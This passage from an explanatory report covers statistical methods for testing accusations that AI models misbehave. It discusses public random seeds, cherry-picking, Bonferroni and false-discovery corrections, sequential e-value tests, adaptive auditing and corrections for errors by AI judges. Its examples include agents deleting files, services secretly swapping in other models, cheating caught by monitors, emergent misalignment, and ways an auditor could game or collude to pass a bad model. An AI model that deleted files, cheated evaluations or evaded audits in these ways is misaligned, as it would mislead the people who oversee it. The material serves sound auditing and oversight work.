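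The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to upload their records before the random seed is generated. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, every county must upload its list of ballots, and counties that audit ballot by ballot must also upload the machine's record of each ballot. All of these files need hashes. At a public meeting on the thirteenth day, randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at least 20 times, and each roll gives one digit of the seed. The state publishes the seed at once, and a public formula based on SHA-256 turns it into a list of ballots to check.

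Other states do much the same. On 28 May 2026, 20 people in Georgia each rolled a ten-sided die to choose batches of ballots from the state's 159 counties (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). That day the state also posted a hash of the machine counts. Anyone can use it to check that the published counts are the ones the audit started with (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). In Pennsylvania's audit of the November 2026 election, ten state employees rolled the dice on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026).

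The hash must come before the dice roll. Otherwise, a dishonest official would have time to adjust the records of the selected ballots, however many people watched the roll.

For an accusation against an AI system, the reviewer could compute the seed of run i as

seed_i = SHA-256(plan hash, public random number, i)

and shorten it to whatever length the software accepts. Including the plan's hash gives two accusations different seeds even if they use the same public number.

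A *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes a new signed random number at regular intervals, can replace the dice. The US standards agency NIST runs one that publishes every minute. Another, drand, publishes every three seconds, and several independent organisations have to cooperate to make each number, so none of them can choose it alone.

Panossian's experiment shows how strict the rules can be. The plan named a single random number from the NIST beacon, due 120 minutes after a reference number. If the number failed to appear within six hours, or its signature was wrong, the experiment would end without a replacement draw. The experiment used the number to assign the two prompt formats and order the requests. It did not use the number to seed the two models, which sampled with their provider's own randomness, so it is a precedent for the timing of the draw but not for seeding the accused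 model.

### One charge, one draw

Even with public randomness, a watchdog could cherry-pick results by registering dozens of versions of the same plan that differ by a comma. Each version has its own hash and therefore its own 52 seeds, so the watchdog could present the worst batch without mentioning the others.

Karamuk and colleagues calculated how much secret redrawing helps a dishonest data owner in their own system, NoCherry. The owner of a private dataset commits to hashes of all its items, and a later drand number decides which items to reveal. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are sampled, an honest draw misses all the bad ones 35% of the time. An owner who secretly makes five draws and shows the best one reveals no bad items 88% of the time.

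Their remedy is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand and have independent servers accept only one commitment under that name. The owner could still see an unfavorable draw, abandon the audit, and blame a server failure. So the auditor later checks the servers' records of what the owner registered, and the audit fails if they show a commitment without a complete set of revealed items.

A reviewer of accusations can do this with a case number. Each case gets one hash, and a case that the watchdog withdraws after the random number appears counts as dismissed. Otherwise the watchdog could compute the seeds, try them privately and drop the cases it would lose.

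A hash of an earlier plan can supply the seeds in place of a beacon, but it gives weaker protection. Liu and Tan derived their 18 seeds this way, so they could not simply pick the ones they liked. This is a good, easy discipline for an honest researcher, but anyone who has the earlier plan can compute the seeds before fixing the later one. A determined watchdog would try the seeds in between, and could then register the scenario in which they produced the most damaging results. Liu and Tan's two plans are dated 14 and 15 May 2026, and there is no sign that they tried the seeds in between.

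Deriving the seeds from the hash of the current plan is no better, because the watchdog can change irrelevant words in the plan until the hash selects enough bad seeds. Suppose the seeds lie between 1 and 10,000, and the watchdog has tried them all on a model with a 1% rate, so it knows about 100 bad seeds. On average, it needs about 65 wordings to get three bad seeds among the 52, and about 80,000 to get six, which a computer can search in seconds. A larger range of seeds prevents the watchdog from trying them all, but it can still run the 52 seeds that each new wording gives. Getting three bad seeds this way takes about 3,400 runs on average, or $34 at one cent per run. Deriving the seeds from a number that nobody can know before the plan is final prevents both searches.

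Karamuk and colleagues' system could also help when the reviewer can't publish the transcripts, perhaps because they contain a company's files. The reviewer would publish a label and a hash for every run, and a beacon's output would determine which transcripts to open. This is good at exposing widespread mislabelling but poor at finding isolated cases. Opening 10% of 1,000 transcripts gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false label if there are 50, but only a 10% chance if there is just one.

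### When the interface offers no seed

A reviewer can still make fresh runs on a service without a seed setting, because the service draws new random numbers for each request. But the reviewer loses a way to prove their own honesty, since they could discard an unwelcome run and start another without leaving a trace. Even a working seed setting provides only part of that proof on a hosted service, because an exact replay can fail even when the reviewer has been honest.

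The plan can make it harder to discard runs. The reviewer can open a new account for the test, so that the bill and usage record show how many runs the reviewer made, and can start numbered runs at set times while both sides watch. Panossian kept the provider's record of every request, but noted that outsiders can't prove how often the provider really executed each one. This problem is more serious if the provider is also the accused developer. In that case, it is worth splitting the 52 runs between two teams that don't answer to each other.

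A public random number can also go into the prompt, for example as a session number. This proves that a transcript is no older than the number, but it doesn't limit how many times somebody ran the prompt. The plan should include the use of the number because it slightly changes the scenario.

### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues also rely on an unpredictable future event, but theirs is the release of a new language model. They want to prevent researchers who use a language model for measurement, such as labeling texts, from adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want. In their protocol, the researcher tries out the method on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and then runs it on the first of these to be released. Because that model wasn't available at registration, the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to it.

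They tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 came from an AI (presumably none). The second was how often the later of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories (about half the time). They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt, format and sampling settings) on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as successfully manipulated if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the later day as lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

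| Task | Manipulated results | Failed on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026 and followed their protocol when the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had manipulated the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the share blocked is 49% to 97%.

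In the food-diary task, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration passed the 53% threshold, and 27% of the manipulated ones passed it again on the next model. A manipulated configuration was therefore hardly more likely to work on the next model than one chosen at random, which is about as well as the protocol could do. The threshold is lenient, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for a conventional 5% test, and neither did so again on the next model. The manipulations carried over more clearly in the peer-review task, where 26% passed again on the next model, compared with a base rate of 12%.

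A researcher who chose the configuration strategically still failed at least 60% of the time. The protocol also detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model would have. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. The protection comes from the commitment and not just from the newer model, because four of the six models released after registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations.

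Testing the next model to be released suits general claims, such as a watchdog's claim that leading AI agents tend to delete files when the disk is full. It doesn't suit a charge against one model. The next model may come from another company, or its developer may have fixed the fault, so a clean result would not clear the model that customers are using now. Fresh seeds also didn't exist when the watchdog made its commitment, and they let the reviewer test the accused model itself. They also put a known limit on the risk of a false accusation, while using the next model only makes manipulation less reliable.

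Thomas and colleagues discuss how a researcher can register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Public registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and OSF eventually makes registrations public. Case numbers likewise make it harder for accusers to hide the plans that didn't work.

### Two hundred accusations at once

An AI watchdog can easily file 200 charges. Suppose all of them are baseless, and every accused model misbehaves at exactly the tolerated 1% rate. If the reviewer tests each charge separately, using 52 runs and a 1.5% risk of false accusation, about three charges will be upheld on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will be. The watchdog can then be rewarded for false accusations even though no one cheated.

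The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false verdict below 5%, each of the 200 tests may have a risk of at most 0.025%. With 52 runs, the reviewer must require five misbehaving runs instead of three, which lowers the power from 90% to 60%. Restoring the power to 90% takes 104 runs per charge, with seven misbehaving runs required. Panossian applied the correction to 20 tests, which lowered the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.25%. Only one of the 20 passed.

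The *false discovery rate* is a less demanding standard. It is the expected share of upheld charges that are baseless. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, starts from each charge's *p-value*, here the probability that a model at the tolerated rate would misbehave in at least as many runs as this one did. The reviewer sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

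k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / 200) × 5%

and then upholds the first k charges. If the tests are independent, as they are with separate seeds, the false discovery rate is at most 5%.

With 52 runs per charge, this comes down to a simple rule:

| Misbehaving runs | p-value | Uphold if at least this many of the 200 charges did as badly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 62 |

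If investigators test 200 charges, chance alone would produce about 0.4 charges with four misbehaving runs. If only one charge has that many, the runs are weak evidence for it, but if 15 do, most of them must be real.

Now suppose that 20 of the 200 charges are true, with a rate of 10%, and the other 180 are baseless. On average, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Usual threshold | True charges upheld (of 20) | Baseless charges upheld (of 180) |
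|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 4 | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 12.1 | 0.03 |

Bonferroni is the better choice if each upheld charge takes a product off the market. If an upheld charge only starts a closer investigation, missing eight true charges out of 20 is worse than upholding, on average, a fraction of a false one, so controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense.

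Both methods count only the charges that reach a fresh test. The count excludes the thousands of scenarios the watchdog tried privately, because the verdict doesn't use those runs. The watchdog can therefore avoid most of the penalty by filing only its best charges.

A watchdog can also try to avoid the Bonferroni penalty by splitting its charges into batches. If it files 200 baseless charges in ten batches of 20, and the reviewer applies Bonferroni to each batch separately, the threshold falls from five misbehaving runs to four. The expected number of false verdicts then rises about tenfold, from 0.035 to 0.37. So the reviewer also has to fix in advance what counts as one batch, for example all the charges that one watchdog files in a year.

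## Can the reviewer stop as soon as the evidence is clear?

If the accused model deletes files in each of the first three fresh runs, the reviewer has little reason to do another 49. After 25 clean runs, the developer will want to know why the runs are continuing. Whether the reviewer can safely stop depends on how they measure the evidence. With an ordinary significance test, they can stop early only if they planned the stop in advance. Other tests let them stop as soon as the evidence is clear, and usually need fewer runs.

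### Why repeated checking misleads

Suppose the reviewer computes the p-value after every run and upholds the charge the first time it is 5% or less. If the tolerated rate is 1%, one misbehaving run among the first five is enough to uphold the charge, as are two among the first 35 or three among the first 82.

A model that misbehaves in exactly 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of failing in the first five runs, which is nearly all of the 5% risk allowed. Later checks add to the risk of a false accusation, which reaches 8.6% by run 52 and 14.3% by run 200.

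The inflation can be much worse. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. They checked the results after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, and stopped at the first p-value below 5%. They wrongly found an effect in 19.5% of trials within the first ten checks and in 37.6% within all 100.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that many common tests are certain to give a significant result eventually if there is no limit on the number of checks. A watchdog that keeps asking for "just ten more runs" can therefore win a baseless case without hiding or faking anything.

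### Wald's sequential test

The classic solution is the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced. The reviewer keeps a running score, which is the likelihood ratio between the alarming rate p₁ and the tolerated rate p₀. After n runs, k of them misbehaving, it is

score = (p₁ / p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^(n − k)

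The score starts at 1. For an alarming rate of 10% and a tolerated rate of 1%, each misbehaving run multiplies the score by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. The reviewer upholds the charge if the score reaches 20, dismisses it if the score falls to 1/10, and otherwise makes another run.

Two misbehaving runs among the first 18 give a score of 100 × 0.909^16, or 21.8, so the reviewer upholds the charge. If the second one comes at run 19, the score is 19.8 and the reviewer continues the test. If the first 25 runs are all clean, the score falls to 0.092 and the reviewer dismisses the charge.

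| Misbehaving runs so far | Uphold if the latest came no later than | Dismiss if no more have come by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Run 25 |
| 1 | – | Run 50 |
| 2 | Run 18 | Run 75 |
| 3 | Run 44 | Run 100 |
| 4 | Run 69 | Run 125 |

The thresholds come from the risks of error the reviewer will accept. The upper threshold is 1 divided by the 5% risk of a false accusation, or 20, and the lower is the 10% risk of dismissing a true charge, or 0.1. The actual risks are lower, at 2.1% and 9.1%, partly because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

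On average, this test takes 32 runs if the true rate is 1%, 39 if it is 5%, and 23 if it is 10%. The fixed test with similar error rates takes 52 runs, though stopping at the third misbehaving run lowers the average to 29 if the true rate is 10%. The sequential test therefore saves the most runs when the accused model is innocent. In a particular case it can still take more than 52 runs, so the plan should set a maximum, and the result should count as inconclusive if the score has reached neither threshold by then.

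Ramdas and Wang give a similar comparison for coin tosses. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of each error. The SPRT needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error risks as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether the true rate of heads is 50% or 60%.

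Accusations based on a comparison need a different sequential test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops one for deciding whether a new robot controller succeeds more often than an old one. The test stops after a few trials when the success rates are far apart and takes longer when they are close.

### A bet against the model's innocence

The score can also be read as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the accused model misbehaves in at most 1% of runs. Before each run, they stake everything they have. Each dollar becomes $10 if the model misbehaves and about 91 cents if it doesn't. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected value of each dollar after the run is

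0.01 × $10 + 0.99 × $0.909 = $1

so the bet is fair. If the rate is below 1%, the gambler loses on average. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes the general form of this game, in which no bet can have a positive expected profit if the hypothesis is true, however cleverly the gambler designs it. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

An *e-process* is a running score that never falls below zero and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 when the reviewer stops, whatever rule the reviewer uses to stop. The likelihood ratio above is an e-process for the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%.

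*Ville's inequality* limits how often such a score can become large. If the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the chance that the gambler's dollar ever grows to $20 against an innocent model is at most 5%, even if the betting never ends. If 1,000 gamblers each start with $1, bet against an innocent model and quit on reaching $20, their expected total at any time is at most $1,000. So on average, at most 50 of them, or 5%, can have reached $20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

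The same reasoning limits the risk of dismissing a true charge. If the true rate is 10% or more, 1 divided by the score is also a fair or losing bet, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.

Ville's inequality holds at every moment simultaneously, so the reviewer can check the evidence after each run and stop for any reason, including running out of budget. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process with a threshold of 20 gave false positives in only 2.2% of trials. That threshold is stricter than necessary for a study that ends at a fixed point. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this excess strictness.

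A second reviewer can also continue where the first one stopped. Ramdas and Wang prove that multiplying the old score by a new one, based only on later runs, gives another valid e-process. If the first reviewer runs out of money at a score of 8, the second needs to multiply it by only 2.5 to uphold the charge. A watchdog that loses can also pay for more runs without raising the false-accusation risk above 5%, as long as the score continues from 0.092 instead of restarting at 1. The score would then have to grow more than 200-fold to uphold the charge.

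*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an e-process and an SPRT on a related charge, that a service secretly replaces the advertised model in some of its answers. The simulations used 2,000 streams of up to 200 queries. The e-process stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a smaller or larger model from the same family, and after about 68 when it was a different model. It detected more than 99% of both kinds of substitution. The rate of false accusations against honest services was 0.45% for the e-process and 2.35% for the SPRT. When only the temperature differed, the audit was nearly always inconclusive, because the e-process reached the threshold in less than 1% of streams.

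### What does the freedom to stop cost?

A test that allows stopping at any time generally has less power than a fixed test of the same length. In Patra and Jha's trials with a real but small effect, three versions of the e-process detected the effect in 17% to 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group. A fixed test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. One version's detection rate rose to 92% by 1,000 pupils per group, and when it found the effect, it typically stopped at about 390 per group. A compromise is to plan a few checks with stricter thresholds. For example, a reviewer could require a p-value below about 0.5% halfway through and below about 4.8% at the end.

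Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, object that a sequential test need not have less power than a fixed one. In their example with 100 observations, an SPRT-type test has 79% power and the best fixed test has 91%. But the reviewer can turn any fixed test into a sequential one by tracking the probability that it will reject in the end, calculated as if the hypothesis were true. At the last observation, this sequential test gives the same verdict as the fixed one.

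This is correct, but "free" does not mean that the test stops early. Suppose two of the first ten runs in the 52-run test misbehave. Upholding the charge at that point would require certainty that at least one of the remaining 42 runs will misbehave, but at the tolerated rate the chance is 34%. The SPRT score would already be 47.

The reviewer can stop sooner by accepting more of the permitted risk of a false accusation. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes stopping once the predicted probability that the fixed test will end in an accusation passes a threshold. By Ville's inequality, the false-accusation risk is then at most the fixed test's risk divided by the threshold. The 52-run test has a risk of about 1.5%, so a threshold of 31% keeps the false-accusation risk below 5%.

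This adds one rule to the 52-run test. The reviewer upholds the charge at once if two of the first 15 runs misbehave. The false-accusation risk rises to 2.2% and the power to 91%. At a true rate of 10%, the average number of runs falls from 29 to 24. This is a good choice for a reviewer who wants a firm limit of 52 runs, but the SPRT clears innocent models faster.

### Choosing the next scenario along the way

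If the charge covers ten scenarios instead of one, the reviewer can keep a separate score for each and combine them. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares several ways to do this when results arrive from all the scenarios in parallel. The Bonferroni method upholds the charge if any one of the ten scores reaches 200. Averaging the scores and requiring 20 is never slower, because a single score of 200 is enough to bring the average to 20. Multiplying the scores is much faster if the model misbehaves a little too often in every scenario, since ten scores of 1.4 give a product of 29. But if one score is 200 and the other nine are 0.5, the product is 0.4, while the average is still just above 20.

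More often, an auditor tries a few cases, notices a possible weakness and looks for more cases like it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues worked out what such a search can prove in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). They call a group of inputs a *failure mode* if it makes up at least a certain share of use (5% in their experiments) and the system's average score on it is below a required level. The *model's null* is the hypothesis that no failure mode exists.

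In each round, the auditor chooses a group, draws a case from it at random, has the answer labelled and updates an e-process. If the model's null hypothesis is true, the model performs well enough in every eligible group, so the e-process does not increase on average whichever group the auditor chooses. The risk of a false accusation therefore stays below 5% even if the auditor studies all the earlier results before choosing each group and stops at any time. The auditor may not handpick cases within a group or choose a group that is too small.

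The simplest of the four tests is a likelihood ratio. If a clean run scores 1, a misbehaving run scores 0 and the required average is 99%, this test can use the factors of 10 and 0.91 from the example above. A second test also lets the auditor adjust the failure rate it bets on as it learns. The other two divide the stake among possible starting times, because an auditor may lose several bets before it finds the weakness. Success with any of these tests shows that the system has a failure mode somewhere, but does not measure the failure rate or establish which group is worst.

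### When does passing an audit count?

Failing to find a fault is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, the *auditor's null*: within m observations, the auditor's strategy will reach a point after which every group it chooses is a failure mode. If the auditor can reject this hypothesis, the system has passed that particular audit.

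They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at refuting the auditor's null hypothesis before observation m, since the auditor might still find a failure mode with its next choice. From then on, a second e-process measures the evidence that the chosen groups are performing well. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the overall risk of wrongly rejecting either one stays at 5% without further correction.

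A pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only under the strong assumption that the auditor's strategy will eventually settle on failing groups whenever a failure mode exists. Zhou and colleagues call this asymptotic consistency. Even then, the guarantee is exact only as the budget grows without limit. A watchdog colluding with the developer could pass a bad model by testing only what the model does well, and the calculation would still be correct.

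The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The required accuracy was 85%. In three versions the system did worse in chemistry, with accuracy as low as 25% to 40% in the most severe one. In a fourth version it had no failure mode. Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 audits for each setting, with at most 250 observations per audit. Their adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict where the system would fail.

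This auditor found failure modes much more often than strategies that sampled evenly across known groups or used a model trained beforehand. It did best with the test that combined adjustable bets and several starting times. The weaker strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those passes were correct as statements about the audits, but they are easy to misread. No method reported a failure mode when there was none, and the better auditors needed considerably more observations before passing such a system.

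The figure of as few as 20 observations comes from an auditor that already knew which group was failing and needed between 15 and 25. The figure is optimistic for an open-ended search, but reasonable for an accusation when the watchdog has already found the weak scenario through private exploration. It also depends on the size of the fault. In the most severe version, the error rate was 60% or more against a tolerated 15%.

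The second experiment used real output from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Eleven categories fell below the required accuracy of 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, but it came to sample the less accurate ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

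Zhou and colleagues tested only automated auditors, so we don't yet know how well people would search. They also warn that when an auditor writes its own test cases, the result applies to the kind of cases it writes, and a failure it finds may affect less than 5% of real use.

### How the guarantee can fail

The reviewer must fix each bet before seeing its outcome. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) likewise requires that the size of the bet and the method of choosing the next case depend only on earlier results. If reviewers could decide after each run whether it had been "just a trial", they could leave out the clean runs. The score would then be multiplied by 10 at every deletion and never fall, so two deletions would be enough to uphold the charge, even if they were a million runs apart.

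For the same reason, the reviewer must count every run, in an order that doesn't depend on the results. This is easy to get wrong when runs happen in parallel. Suppose the reviewer starts 100 runs at once and scores them as they finish, and a run that deletes the files ends much sooner than one that does the job. The misbehaving runs will be scored first, and any two of them will push the score to 100. A model with the tolerated 1% rate would then be wrongly accused 26% of the time. The reviewer can prevent this by numbering the runs in advance and scoring them in that order. Working in batches of ten still saves time, though a few runs will turn out to be unnecessary.

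A poorly chosen alarming rate doesn't raise the false-accusation risk, but it wastes runs. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the tolerated rate is 1%. This table shows the score after ten runs, one of them misbehaving:

| Alarming rate used for the bet | Score after ten runs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.11 |

If the model misbehaves in 10% of runs, the score reaches 20 after about 21 runs with the right bet and about 50 with the timid one. With the reckless bet, the score shrinks towards zero, even though the model misbehaves ten times as often as it should. The score from the bet on 10% also tends to fall when the true rate is below about 4%. At a true rate of 3%, a reviewer using that bet would dismiss the charge about 77% of the time.

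A reviewer who is unsure of the rate can split the stake. With half on 10% and half on 50%, the first half must grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about five more runs if the true rate is 10%. The reviewer can also estimate the rate from earlier runs, but this can reduce the power when there is little data, as in Koning and van Meer's example, where it fell from 79% to 47%.

Early stopping also distorts the estimated misbehaviour rate. If the reviewer upholds the charge at the second misbehaving run, the observed rate is at least 2 in 18, or 11%, even if the true rate is 1%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this. The reviewer should report a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the true rate. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, but is valid whenever the reviewer stops.

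## Which errors does the confidence interval leave out?

A 95% interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for labelling mistakes by the judge or for dependence between runs. It also applies only to the test conditions, which may differ from those in which customers use the model. More runs won't necessarily reduce these errors, so a large test can produce a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

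### Mislabelled runs

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. If the true misbehaviour rate is p, then on average

flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

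Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate flags 3 runs in 100. The corrected rate is (3 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 1.1%. On average, only about one of the three flagged runs is real misbehaviour.

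The flagged share can also be too low, because the judge misses some cases. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For this judge, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that. Most disputed rates are far below 17%, so a judge's mistakes usually make the accused model's rate look too high.

The correction sometimes gives a negative rate, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 surveys. Three flagged runs in 200 would give −0.6% here. False positives alone could easily explain such a result.

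These mistakes greatly increase the risk of a false accusation in the test that uses 52 runs and upholds the charge if three or more are flagged. The judge flags 2% of runs even if the model never misbehaves, so the test upholds the charge against such a model about 9% of the time. If the model misbehaves at the tolerated rate of 1%, the judge flags 2.9% of its runs, and the risk of a false accusation is 19%, compared with 1.5% if the judge made no mistakes.

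One remedy is to convert the tolerated and alarming rates into the shares of runs the judge would be expected to flag before designing the test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for developers who want to certify that a model's failure rate is low, and the same conversion works for accusations. With this judge, a tolerated rate of 1% becomes a flagged share of 2.9%, and an alarming rate of 10% becomes 10.8%. Telling these apart with 90% power takes 84 runs, with an accusation made if at least six are flagged. The risk of a false accusation is then 3.5%.

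The sequential test needs the same change. With the original factors of 10 and 0.91, the score of a model that never misbehaves grows by 9% per run on average, because the judge flags 2% of its runs. The score therefore isn't an e-process, and the 5% limit on false accusations doesn't apply. With the converted rates, a flagged run multiplies the score by 3.75 instead of 10.

### How well does the reviewer know the judge?

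The 90% and 2% are themselves estimates, which come from runs that people have also labelled. Write f for the flagged share among n runs, s for the sensitivity and a for the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate p̂ as

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p̂)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p̂² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − a)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and misbehaving runs that people labelled to check the judge. The interval they recommend also makes small adjustments for low counts.

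Suppose the judge flags 30 runs in 1,000. If the reviewer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the true rate of misbehavior would be 0.1% to 2.6%. If the reviewer estimates them from 100 clean runs and 100 misbehaving ones, the interval is 0% to 4.1%. An unlimited number of new runs would lower the upper limit only to about 3.7%, because the reviewer would still be unsure how many flags are mistakes.

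When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false-positive rate. In this example, uncertainty about that rate adds over a thousand times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the sensitivity does. Most of the runs that people label to check the judge should therefore be clean. Some of these should look like misbehaviour, such as runs where an agent deletes its own temporary files, because they test the judge better than runs where the agent deletes nothing.

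Having to estimate the judge's accuracy reduces the test's power. Feng and colleagues compared their test with one that used the judge's true error rates. With 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, every practical method they tried had less power than that ideal test. When the judge is poor, a small test with only human labels can be better than a large one that relies on the judge.

The judge's error rates may also differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate was 38 percentage points on one model's answers and only 9 points on the other's. The correction divides by this gap, so a gap of 9 points multiplies any mistake by about 11. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one comparison ranked the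 worse model above the better one with high confidence. So if a watchdog alleges that a new version misbehaves more than its predecessor, the reviewer has to check the judge on runs of both versions.

### When should a person read the flagged runs?

Removing false positives is often easier than correcting for them. In the example with 30 flagged runs, suppose a person reads all 30 and confirms ten. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of confirmed misbehaviour is 0.5% to 1.8%, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives 0.5% to 2.0%. This is narrower than the interval for a judge whose error rates are known exactly, and it takes only 30 human labels. The lower limit holds whatever the sensitivity, because missed cases can only make the true rate higher.

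In the 52-run test, a person who spends half an hour on each run needs 26 hours to label them all. Reading only the runs the judge flags takes about three hours on average if the misbehaviour rate is 10%, and less than one hour if it is 1%. If the person catches every false positive, the false-accusation risk falls to about 1.2%. The power is 86% instead of 90%, because the judge still misses a tenth of the misbehaving runs.

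A person should therefore read every flagged run whenever false positives alone could plausibly change the verdict. In the 52-run test, the charge needs at least three confirmed runs, so it fails if the judge flags two or fewer. If the judge flags three or more, the person reads the flagged runs and can stop after confirming the third. If it flags 40, reading a handful is enough to check that the judge is applying the rubric correctly.

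Reading flagged runs doesn't reveal the cases the judge missed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute adjusted an automated monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI still presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. To use such a rate to clear a model, a developer would also need someone to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

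### The same answers, from 3.7% to 12.9%

In the cases so far, each run either was or wasn't misbehaviour, and the judge sometimes misclassified it. When a behaviour is harder to define, the measured rate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the judge's errors. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper on the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI, tested this by scoring the same answers in several ways.

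They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow topic makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained a small Llama model on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, then collected 150 answers to each of eight questions. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The cutoff for counting a coherent answer as misaligned was an alignment score of 30.

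| Judge and scoring method | Cutoff scores don't count | Cutoff scores count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average of possible scores | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Changing the cutoff from "below 30" to "30 or below" more than doubles GPT-4o mini's rate, even though the model's answers are identical, presumably because judges tend to give round scores. For another team's model, trained on legal data, the same change moves the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, removes this problem because the average is rarely a whole number, but it doesn't remove the difference between judges.

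About 900 of the answers were coherent, so an ordinary 95% interval for a rate of 3.7% is roughly 2.6% to 5.2%, which excludes all the other rates in the table. A watchdog could report 12.9% and the developer 3.7% from the same answers, each with a narrow interval. The plan therefore has to specify the judge's exact version and how to treat a score on the boundary. Gupta and colleagues advise using such rates as relative measures, for example to compare two models under the same judge, and not as absolute measures of safety.

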